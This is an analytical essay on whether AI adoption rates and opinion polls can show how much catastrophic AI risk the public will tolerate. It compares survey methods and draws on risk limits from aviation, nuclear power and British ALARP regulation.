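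Rapid adoption shows that the public accepts AI's risks only if users chose AI freely and knew about those risks. The risks must also depend on users' choice, and users must have had a way to avoid them. Finally, users must be entitled to accept the risks on behalf of people who don't use AI.

### What users chose and what they knew

Much AI use is voluntary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42 percent of American adults use chatbots to search for information and 25 percent use them for fun. Many of these people could go back to an ordinary search engine or a book.

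Other use is harder to count as a choice. In the same survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who looks up a train time sees the summary because a search company put it there. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had ever read one, and people who don't know whether they have used a product can hardly be said to accept its risks. Adoption also does worse on the test of independence, because a company that profits from AI can raise the adoption figures by changing what its search page displays.

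Employers often choose the AI tools their workers use. An employee may also learn to use AI because she expects that she will otherwise lose her job to a colleague who already has. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, reviewed 13 polls and found that job loss was by far the biggest fear about AI, and that workers were wary of AI even as they used it more. Starr put motor vehicles on his involuntary curve, and if driving to work counts as involuntary, so does much of the use of AI in offices.

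Price also affects adoption, as it did with cars. *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), a podcast by a16z, a venture capital firm with large interests in technology, describes both rapid adoption and a collapse in the cost of AI. When a useful product becomes cheap or free, more people use it even if their view of its dangers stays the same.

Anyone who uses a chatbot for a month will learn that it makes mistakes, but ordinary use teaches people nothing about the risk of catastrophe. In an earlier YouGov poll, 36 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People rated their own knowledge, and the better informed may differ in other ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that people who understand AI have looked into the danger and dismissed it.

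Even a very well-informed user of AI has no measured probability of catastrophe to accept. Otway and Cohen complained that accident statistics record the actual level of risk, while people act on the level they perceive. AI catastrophe has no such statistics, so the actual level is unknown too. Adoption could therefore show at most that people accept the risk, whatever its size. A regulator could not derive a limit from that, because the risk might be one in a million or one in ten.

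### One user's share of the risk

Even if every user had chosen AI freely and had a good estimate of the risk, adoption could not measure their tolerance for it, because one person's use hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use AI, and that their use funds increasingly powerful models, which adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Each user's equal share of that increase is 0.01 / 1,200,000,000, or about 1 in 120 billion. If a user values her own life at $10 million, the added risk to her from her own use costs her less than a hundredth of a cent, so a chatbot that saves her a minute is worth using.

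The result hardly depends on the size of the collective risk:

| Chance of catastrophe added by everyone's use | One user's share | Cost to her of her own share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 12 trillion | 0.00008 cents |
| 1% | 1 in 120 billion | 0.008 cents |
| 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion | 0.4 cents |

Even in the last row, where everyone's combined use brings a 50 percent chance of extinction, she loses less than half a cent by joining in. If she stops, she gives up the chatbot and still faces almost all of that risk. Using it makes sense for her whether she thinks society should tolerate no more than one chance in a million or would accept one in ten. Her use is compatible with any tolerance for the collective risk, so we can't infer her tolerance from it.

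The risk of AI catastrophe is more like air pollution than like the risk of skiing. A skier who thinks the slopes are too dangerous can avoid the risk by staying at home, so the number of people who keep skiing is some evidence of how much danger skiers will accept. But a commuter may drive to work every day and still vote for stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Her own car makes no noticeable difference to the air and a limit on all cars would, so her driving doesn't show that she is content with the air as it is.

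One might object that the example counts only the danger to the user herself. An added 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or one for every 15 users. Someone who cared equally about every life and accepted dividing these deaths equally among users would have a strong reason to stop. Most users who don't stop may think the risk is much smaller, or care less about strangers than about themselves. They may also expect the company to build its next model with or without them, in which case an equal share overstates what they add. Most have probably never thought about it. A regulator couldn't infer from any of these explanations what limit users would want for everyone.

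The example also explains how the same people can use AI and fear it. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in late October 2025. Fifty-eight percent had used a chatbot, and 85 percent of those users (49 percent of all adults) had found chatbots helpful. Yet 63 percent of adults thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

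The published totals don't show how many people held both views, but they set a minimum. If 49 percent found chatbots helpful and 63 percent expected a loss of control, at least 12 percent of adults must have done both, give or take sampling error. The minimum overlap between finding chatbots helpful and fearing AI destroying humanity is only about 2 percent, though it would be about 26 percent if the two answers were unrelated. The real figure is probably well above the minimum, unless nearly all the fear is among people who have never found a chatbot useful.

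The poll's results on fear are hard to interpret because respondents were asked what was likely "at some point in the future", which could mean next year or in a thousand years. In the same set of questions, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 percent expected both that and an AI too advanced to control. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, which suggests that many people answered quickly. The poll is good evidence that use and worry coexist, but poor evidence of what probability people assign to extinction, and it included no question about what probability they would accept.

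Americans' opinion of AI has recently worsened even as more of them use it, which also suggests that rising use does not mean rising acceptance. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 51 percent of American adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about. That was up from 37 percent a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, were the most likely to expect it to harm society.

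People could mean these answers and still keep using AI, since, given the arithmetic, they have little reason to stop. Their continued use is therefore not enough for a defender of the adoption argument to dismiss the answers as grumbling.

### People who do not use AI

OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 15 percent of humanity. Other companies have users too, but billions of people are still exposed to AI's risks without using it. Even in the United States, 51 percent of adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said they didn't use chatbots.

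AI users can't be presumed to speak for non-users, because the two groups disagree. A regulator who treated adoption as public acceptance would mainly be counting the views of the people who like AI most. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that 62 percent of Americans who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47 percent of all Americans. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a poll of more than 10,000 Americans, found that the most frequent users had a very high opinion of AI but were a relatively small group, and that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe.

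Buying a product does not give users the authority to accept its risks for other people. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* follows the philosopher Carl Cranor in applying the distinction between chosen and imposed risks to public policy. People are free to climb mountains and scuba dive despite the danger, but that does not justify a policy that exposes everyone else to the same level of risk. A chatbot subscription does not justify such a policy either, even if the subscriber has read every warning about the product.

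### The votes against data centres

In November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, and they sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported that month. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A defender of adoption might argue that a public that really feared AI would use its vote, and in these measures some of the American public did vote, if not on AI itself then on the buildings that house it.

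These votes are in some ways better evidence than adoption figures of what people will accept. People who never use AI could vote, and a local majority could change what happened locally, whereas a single customer who cancels a subscription changes almost nothing. If behaviour counts as evidence about AI, a vote to keep a data centre out should count at least as much as a visit to a chatbot.

But the votes don't show that people reject the risk of catastrophe. According to Capital B, opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These problems affect the town that hosts the data centre, and the town can avoid them by refusing it. Catastrophic risk doesn't depend on where the computers are. If a county turns a data centre away and the developer builds it elsewhere, the county saves water but still faces the same chance of an engineered pandemic. A voter who dismisses fears of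 catastrophe has good reason to vote against a data centre that would raise her electricity bill. Another who fears catastrophe above everything might vote for it because her town needs the tax revenue and rejecting it would only move it elsewhere.

The places that voted were not a random sample of the country either, because measures usually reach the ballot where a dispute has already begun. Voters could choose only between restricting construction and leaving it alone, and neither option named a probability of disaster. Campaigners who cite these results as a public verdict on catastrophic risk make the same mistake as those who cite the number of ChatGPT users. A referendum on a national risk limit would be better evidence than either, because people would at least be voting on the risk itself.

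### The risks that users do accept

Adoption is much better evidence about the ordinary risks of using AI. A man who asks a chatbot for recipes, for example, has chosen to use it, and after a few bad recipes he knows roughly how often it goes wrong. He eats the results himself and can go back to a cookbook whenever he likes. If he keeps using the chatbot, we can fairly conclude that he finds the errors tolerable given the convenience. When millions of people do the same, regulators have a good reason not to ban recipe chatbots for occasional errors.

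The same reasoning applies to wasted time, clumsy writing and some loss of privacy. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, so many users must know about that risk and use AI anyway. Some of them may have given up on privacy, though, and their use is weaker evidence that they accept the risk than it would be if they approved of the trade.

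The reasoning weakens when a risk is harder to see or falls on someone else. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20 percent of adults get medical advice from chatbots. A patient may never learn that the advice was wrong, so she doesn't learn the error rate through repeated use the way the man with the recipes does. A parent who asks on behalf of a child is taking a risk with someone else's health. Emotional dependence can build so slowly that a user doesn't notice it. Only 3 percent of users in the Yahoo/YouGov poll felt addicted to chatbots, which is reassuring, though people often recognise an addiction late. For these kinds of risks, officials need evidence about the harm itself as well as about how many people keep using the product.

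Adoption is also evidence of benefit, and any tolerance for risk depends on the benefit. In the Pew survey, 30 percent of adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent said that they hurt it. A regulator who ignored this benefit would set the limit on risk too low. But a limit on frontier AI mostly governs models that companies have yet to release, so the regulator should weigh what the next model would add to the benefits people already have. Someone who is happy with her present chatbot has not shown that she would accept more danger for a better one. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly.

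## What people say when polled about acceptable odds

If people's conduct can't reveal how much catastrophic risk they would accept, pollsters can ask them. Fischhoff and four colleagues did this for older technologies in a 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, as an alternative to Starr's use of economic statistics. They collected expressed preferences, which are those people state when asked.

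### How Fischhoff and colleagues answered Starr

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes and repeats an earlier study of 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, skiing and food colouring. Some first judged how much each item benefits society, and the others judged the risk of dying from it. Everyone then decided whether the present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who found it too high also wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to become. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth the restrictions it required.

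In half of their judgments, the people in Oregon said an activity should be safer, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society accepts the risks of established technologies. When the researchers adjusted each risk to the level people said they would accept, activities with larger benefits still tended to have higher acceptable risks, as Starr had found, although the relationship was weak.

Participants also rated each item on nine qualities, such as how new the risk is and how far a person can control it. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, summarised most of these ratings. Risks score high on dread if they can kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal and frighten people at gut level. They score high on unfamiliarity if they are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed. Nuclear power scored high on both, which helps to explain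 why it can feel more dangerous than driving even though cars kill far more people. AI was not on the list, but an AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both too.

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to a more varied group of Americans online and kept the answers of 75. People still ranked the risks in much the same order, and dread and unfamiliarity still summarised the ratings. Judgments of what was acceptable had changed much more.

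| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| "Should be safer" | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable as it is | 40% | 66% |
| "Could be riskier" | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation between benefit and acceptable risk | 0.31 to 0.42 | −0.19 to −0.12 (not significant) |

Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that people asked for less extra safety mainly because many of the activities had become safer. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they thought greatest, but by 2013 this link had disappeared. One reason, they suggest more tentatively, may be that participants had come to believe that scientists understood nearly all of these risks well. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average they wanted handguns hardly any safer and skiing about ten times safer. Dread and unfamiliarity accounted for 60 percent of the differences in how risky the activities seemed, but only 21 percent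 of the differences in how much risk people would accept. A regulator therefore can't work out how much AI risk people would tolerate just from knowing that AI frightens them.

Both studies also produced multiples instead of probabilities, and the meaning of a multiple depends on the baseline a person has in mind. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching notes on risk perception, reports that League members estimated yearly US deaths from smoking at 6,900, when the technical estimate was 150,000. If one of them asked for smoking to become twice as safe, it's unclear whether she would accept 75,000 deaths a year or 3,450.

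### Likelihood, worry and tolerance

Pollsters ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, how worried they are about it, or what probability of it they would accept. Only the last question measures risk tolerance. A woman might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, rarely think about it, and still want AI companies to stop until the chance is below one in a million. If a pollster asked her only how likely extinction is, a careless reader might mistake her answer of 10 percent for the risk she is willing to accept.

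Most published numbers are estimates of likelihood. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated a median of 15 percent and a mean of 26 percent. Neither figure describes a typical answer well, because the most common answer was about 1 percent, and about 13 percent of people would choose exactly zero. In the same poll, 68 percent worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

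More recent polling also shows a gap between how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and how much they worry about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters by The Argument, a magazine. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" goes too far, since voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. The results also don't show that these voters accept the risk, because the survey didn't ask whether they did.

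Even a poll question that uses the word "risk" may not specify the size of the risk. In October 2025 Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 people whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25 percent said yes. Someone could honestly say yes whether they believed the chance was one in a million or one in two.

### What 933 Australians would trade

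Polls that ask about acceptable odds are much rarer. One is the 2025 round of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA, which questioned 933 Australians. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates its technical report to November 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, presents the main results:

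- 94 percent expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a delay of 50 years.
- Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The aviation figure is the easiest to quote but the least informative. Aviation regulators set numerical limits, but few passengers know them, and a respondent who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of inspections, licences and crash investigators. Hardly anyone would say that a powerful technology should be less safe than an aeroplane if they could have the extra safety without giving anything up. Participants in the 2013 replication had to consider costs, and on average they would have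 accepted slightly more risk in commercial aviation than they believed it carried.

The question about delay is better because it makes people weigh safety against time. Someone who supports waiting ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk thinks that having advanced AI ten years sooner is not worth those 4.5 points. Spread evenly, that is less than half a point of risk for each year gained. If the 50-year delay brought the same reduction, its supporters would accept less than a tenth of a point for each year. This is closer to what regulators need than a statement of concern, because they constantly have to decide whether a safety measure is worth the time it takes.

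Respondents who supported the delay preferred a 0.5 percent risk to a 5 percent risk, but they may still consider 0.5 percent too high. Their answer also doesn't show how much longer they would wait for a lower risk, for instance whether they would accept another ten years of delay to get from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent.

The last result comes closest to measuring tolerance, and the refusals are striking. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives. If the offer would give her 60 more years unless a catastrophe killed her at once, she should accept any risk up to one in three. Half of the sample refused a risk of one in a hundred. They may have been thinking of their children or of everyone else who would die. Some may have doubted that anyone could deliver the benefits, and others may object to gambling with humanity at any odds. These motives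 imply different limits. A person who doubts the benefits might accept a 1 percent risk if the benefits were more credible, whereas a person who objects to the gamble would refuse a risk of one in a billion.

The answers also vary enormously with the benefit offered. Since 94 percent wanted AI to be as safe as aviation and only half rejected the 1 percent gamble, at least 44 percent of the sample must have wanted aviation-level safety without rejecting the gamble. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as one in 30 million, and 1 percent is 300,000 times as much. These answers can be consistent, because people can reasonably accept more danger for 20 extra years of life than for a better search engine. But SARA doesn't supply one number that a regulator could write into a rule for all frontier models, since any number would have to be stated with the benefit people were considering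 when they gave it.

### How AI came out 4,000 times riskier than flying

The headline of Noetel's article is based on comparing public expectations with forecasts. Flying carries a one in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year, while forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent. Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than people expect it to be, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

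Dividing 2 percent by one in 30 million gives 600,000, which doesn't match the published result. That ratio would mean little anyway, because the 2 percent risk covers three-quarters of a century and the one-in-30-million risk covers a single flight. Noetel doesn't set out the calculation, but comparing expected deaths per year gives a figure close to the published one.

It needs two more figures from the forecasting tournament that produced the 2 and 12 percent. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, the economist Ezra Karger explains that "catastrophe" there meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity. The 2 percent came from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter questions, and the 12 percent came from AI specialists. (Noetel credits both estimates to people with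 proven records, which is true only of the first group.) The superforecasters put the chance of outright extinction at 0.38 percent, leaving 1.62 percent for lesser catastrophes. If extinction kills 8 billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the expected deaths are

0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0162 × 800 million ≈ 43 million.

Over 75 years this comes to about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll of commercial aviation. The specialists' figures, 3 percent for extinction and 12 percent for any catastrophe, imply about 28,000 times the aviation toll. The first figure matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill roughly 580,000 people a year with 320 people on each plane.

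The comparison is defensible if it concerns average deaths per year worldwide, but a regulator interested in the danger to one person would get a different ratio. On the superforecasters' numbers, each person's yearly risk of dying from AI is about one in 14,000, while someone who takes four flights a year has a one in 7.5 million yearly risk of dying in a crash.

| What the comparison sets side by side | AI's risk as a multiple of aviation's |
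|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 and death on one flight (mismatched units) | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths a year worldwide, AI specialists | about 28,000 |
| Expected deaths a year worldwide, superforecasters | about 3,900 |
| One person's yearly risk, superforecasters, and four flights a year | about 540 |

AI comes out far riskier than flying in every row, so Noetel's broader point holds whichever units are used. But it depends entirely on the forecasts, which the survey can't confirm. The image of daily plane crashes is also misleading, because five crashes a day would give the public an accident record within a week, and governments would ground the fleet. The 580,000 deaths a year are an average over possible outcomes. The superforecasters give a 98 percent chance of no such catastrophe and a small chance of one that kills hundreds of millions of people or everyone.

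### Support for rules and the interests of sponsors

Polls on regulation don't settle how much AI risk people will tolerate, though campaigners sometimes cite them as if they did. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A legislator can use these results to judge whether voters would punish her for supporting a safety bill. They don't help her decide how much risk the bill should allow, because a voter who puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion may still want an off switch if it sounds cheap.

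The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI likely to do "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 61 percent. This result is a good reason to require safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much risk people would tolerate once safeguards were in place.

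Both organisations have an interest in the answers. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced that the institute would study public opinion and advocate policies. Ready Research and The University of Queensland, which designed SARA, wanted it to generate "evidence for action" towards safer AI. These interests don't make the data false. An AI company would have the opposite interest and would no doubt prefer to ask about benefits such as curing diseases. As far as independence goes, a poll from either side is weaker evidence than one from an organisation with no stake in the result.

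A sponsor's influence can be hard to detect from the results alone. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Australians thought AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) puts the figure at 46 percent, so the campaign group found less concern than the foreign-policy think tank. But 98 percent of Lowy's respondents chose one of its two answers, and the campaign's poll probably left more room for people who were undecided or thought the risks and benefits were about equal. The campaign's interest is easier to see in its summary, which calls the 46 percent "most".

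Sponsors have more influence over which questions pollsters ask at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people to find out how to mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The paper advises campaigners to focus on harms close to people's lives. That may be sound politics, but a campaign that follows it has little reason to pay for a careful poll on acceptable odds of extinction.

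### Tiny probabilities and the options on offer

Regulators often limit other risks to around one in a million or lower, and most people have no practice with such numbers. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and extinction. When the host asked whether she meant there was no chance, she said the chance was not zero, maybe 15 percent. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths, though 15 percent can pass for a low number in ordinary conversation.

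Survey forms can make the difficulty worse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which people gave the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0 and ran to 100 percent in steps of 1 percent. A respondent who believed the chance was one in a thousand had to choose between zero and 1 percent, which is ten times her estimate. If a pollster used the same slider for acceptable risk, the smallest answer above zero would be 10,000 times one in a million.

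Karger and his colleagues tested how much the form of a question affects people's answers. They asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. They then gave the same people examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

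Under the expected-deaths method, an extinction risk of one in 30 million amounts to fewer than four deaths a year, about a fortieth as many as flying causes. The same people would put AI far above the aviation standard or well below it, depending on which survey form they filled in. With other wordings, the answers vary even more.

| Poll | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Verbal scale | 66% "not at all likely" |
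| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Percentage, by 2100 | Median 15% |
| Karger's survey, first round | Percentage, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Karger's survey, second round | "1 in X", after seeing examples | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Roy Morgan, 2025 | Yes or no, within two decades | 25% "yes" |
| Jain, 2026 | Likely or not | 27% "likely" |

These polls differ in their samples, dates and time horizons as well as their wording, so only the two rounds of Karger's survey isolate the effect of the form. The reference odds may correct the answers of people who don't know how large 2 percent is, or the tiny numbers may bias answers downward. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and chosen whichever number on the form was closest to that.

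A poll on acceptable odds would have the same weakness. Someone who wants AI to be extremely safe will probably tick the strictest box, whether that is one in ten thousand or one in a billion, so the poll would measure its designer's idea of extreme safety. SARA's 1 percent gamble has a related problem, because people who refuse it could have any tolerance from zero to just under 1 percent, which includes nearly all the limits anyone might seriously propose.

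Answers of zero are hard to interpret. When a poll asks how likely AI extinction is, a person who answers zero may think it impossible, think it very improbable, or find the subject silly. When a poll asks how much risk is acceptable, zero may be a considered refusal to gamble with other people's lives or a protest against AI companies. If more than half of the public really accepted no risk, the median tolerance would be zero and no frontier model could meet it. A follow-up question could separate people who answer zero for different reasons, for example by asking whether they would also refuse a risk smaller than that of an asteroid strike.

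Asking people about a danger can change how they see it. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of extinction by 2100 without giving them a list, about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents included AI, according to Rethink Priorities. People who have never thought about a danger must form a view of it on the spot. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Members of the public who are new to the idea are even more open to influence from such questions than specialists are.

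Self-selection also affects poll results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, before the talk began, was between 40 and 60 percent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. People who attend an evening talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and this audience also chose from preset ranges, while the researchers wrote in a number.

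### Whether people have a tolerance to report

Many people may not have decided what risk of AI catastrophe they would tolerate until an interviewer asks. People can tell a pollster what they thought of their last flight because they took it, but few have ever considered whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is too high a risk to accept for faster medical research. They answer in a few seconds from whatever the question brings to mind. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology and political science and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

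Fischhoff's team answered this objection in their instructions, which told participants that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but no more so than voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or road safety. Voters never have all the information either. This is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the public's view altogether, because otherwise officials or companies usually make the same judgment with the same gaps in information. It is less convincing as a defence of precise numbers, because voters in a referendum answer yes or no after weeks of argument and don't have to give a probability.

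The study's design also allowed a test of whether people invented their answers on the spot. If they did, those who had spent half an hour thinking about benefits should have accepted more risk than those who had been thinking about death. In the 2013 replication, Fox-Glassman and Weber assigned people to the two groups at random and found no significant difference overall in how much safer they wanted the activities to be, which is some evidence of a stable attitude. However, the groups were small, and their averages sometimes differed widely on single items. People who had first judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while those who had first judged benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Participants also agreed less about how much safer each activity should be than about how risky it was. A legislator might use the average answers to rank technologies by public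 concern, but would be unwise to write a specific figure such as 7.9 into law.

This kind of split-sample test, which gives random halves of a sample different versions of a question, is the best available way to address doubts about wording, but it works only if nothing else changes. After criticism, YouGov revised its extinction poll to ask people first how likely AI was to end humanity, and then to ask only those who thought it possible how concerned they were. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. These were sensible improvements, but YouGov made them all at once and also switched from sampling adults to sampling citizens, so a comparison with its earlier poll can't isolate the effect of any one change.

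Karger hopes to improve how researchers ask about small probabilities by practising on risks with known frequencies. In the interview he asked the podcast's host for the odds of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million, then moved to one in 70,000 after hearing the odds for lightning, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. This exercise can show which form of question produces accurate estimates, but not accurate measures of tolerance, because tolerance has no true figure to check against. A pollster can only check whether people's answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

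SARA's trade-off questions would be a good place to start. Half of a new sample could consider a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the other half a delay that cuts it from 0.05 percent to 0.005 percent. The second delay removes only a hundredth as much risk. If 80 percent supported it as well, people would be responding to the words "ten times safer" and ignoring the probabilities. If support were much lower for the second delay, that would be good reason to think they were weighing the risk against the wait.

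A question about the highest acceptable risk needs a similar check. The pollster would state the benefit, the period and the people exposed, then offer half the sample a list of odds from one in ten to one in 100,000 and the other half a list from one in 1,000 to one in a billion. If the two groups' median answers were within a factor of ten, a regulator could use them as a rough starting range for the country polled, but should use neither if they were a thousandfold apart.

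## Limits borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries

Other industries already have numerical risk limits of the kind that polls have failed to supply for AI. Most of the Australians in the SARA survey wanted AI to be as safe as flying, and aviation has a written limit. Under US guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues quote, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A government could copy such a figure into a rule for frontier AI without consulting the public. Whether the rule deserved respect would depend on how the industry arrived at the figure and whether it still makes sense when everyone alive is at risk.

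### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

Regulators set separate limits on the risk to one person and the risk of a disaster. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one exposed person. The standard account is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote for the general public and revised in 1992. An individual risk figure is of little use unless the analyst specifies who that person is. The risk from hang-gliding is tiny when averaged over the whole nation, but much higher for people who hang-glide. For a chemical plant, analysts imagine a person who lives, say, half a mile away and add up the chances that each kind of accident would kill her, allowing for the weather and whether she is indoors.

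Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills at least a given number of people. It needs its own limit because individual risk doesn't depend on how many people share it. A plant in a desert and a plant in a city might each expose their nearest neighbour to a risk of one in a million, but only the city plant could kill thousands of people in one accident. Regulators usually draw the societal limit as a line on a graph of *F* against *N*, where *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The line slopes downwards, and an operator's curve must stay below it.

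A societal limit can't replace an individual one either. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of limits around the world by Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of an oil pipeline that avoids cities but runs past one small community. The pipeline's societal risk may be low while the risk to each person in that community is unacceptably high.

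ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the duty in British law to reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 30 years. The valve would prevent 0.75 expected deaths. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £1.5 million. If it costs £3 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

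The Health and Safety Executive combines this duty with two numerical limits. It prohibits an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, except in extraordinary circumstances, even if that puts the operator out of business. It asks for no further improvement if the risk is below the lower limit. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk, and the closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before the operator can decline it.

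The Executive therefore considers a risk below the upper limit tolerable only while somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. Adopting that limit for AI without ALARP would permit any risk below it, even one that could be reduced further.

### The main limits and their units

| What the limit covers | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | per flight-hour |
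| Death of a worker, maximum tolerable (UK) | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | per year |
| Death of a member of the public from one large plant, maximum tolerable (UK) | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | per year |
| The same, benchmark for a new nuclear power station (UK) | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | per year |
| Death of a person, broadly acceptable (UK) | 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | per year |
| Death of a nuclear plant's neighbour in a reactor accident (US) | 1 in 2 million (5 × 10⁻⁷) | per year |
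| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | per reactor-year |

In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission derived its limit on the risk to people living near a reactor from the principle that nuclear power should add nothing significant to the dangers people already face. It took "nothing significant" to mean no more than 0.1 percent. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was 5 in 10 million a year. Oddly, if a country with more dangerous roads applied the same percentage to its own accident death rate, its reactors could be more dangerous too.

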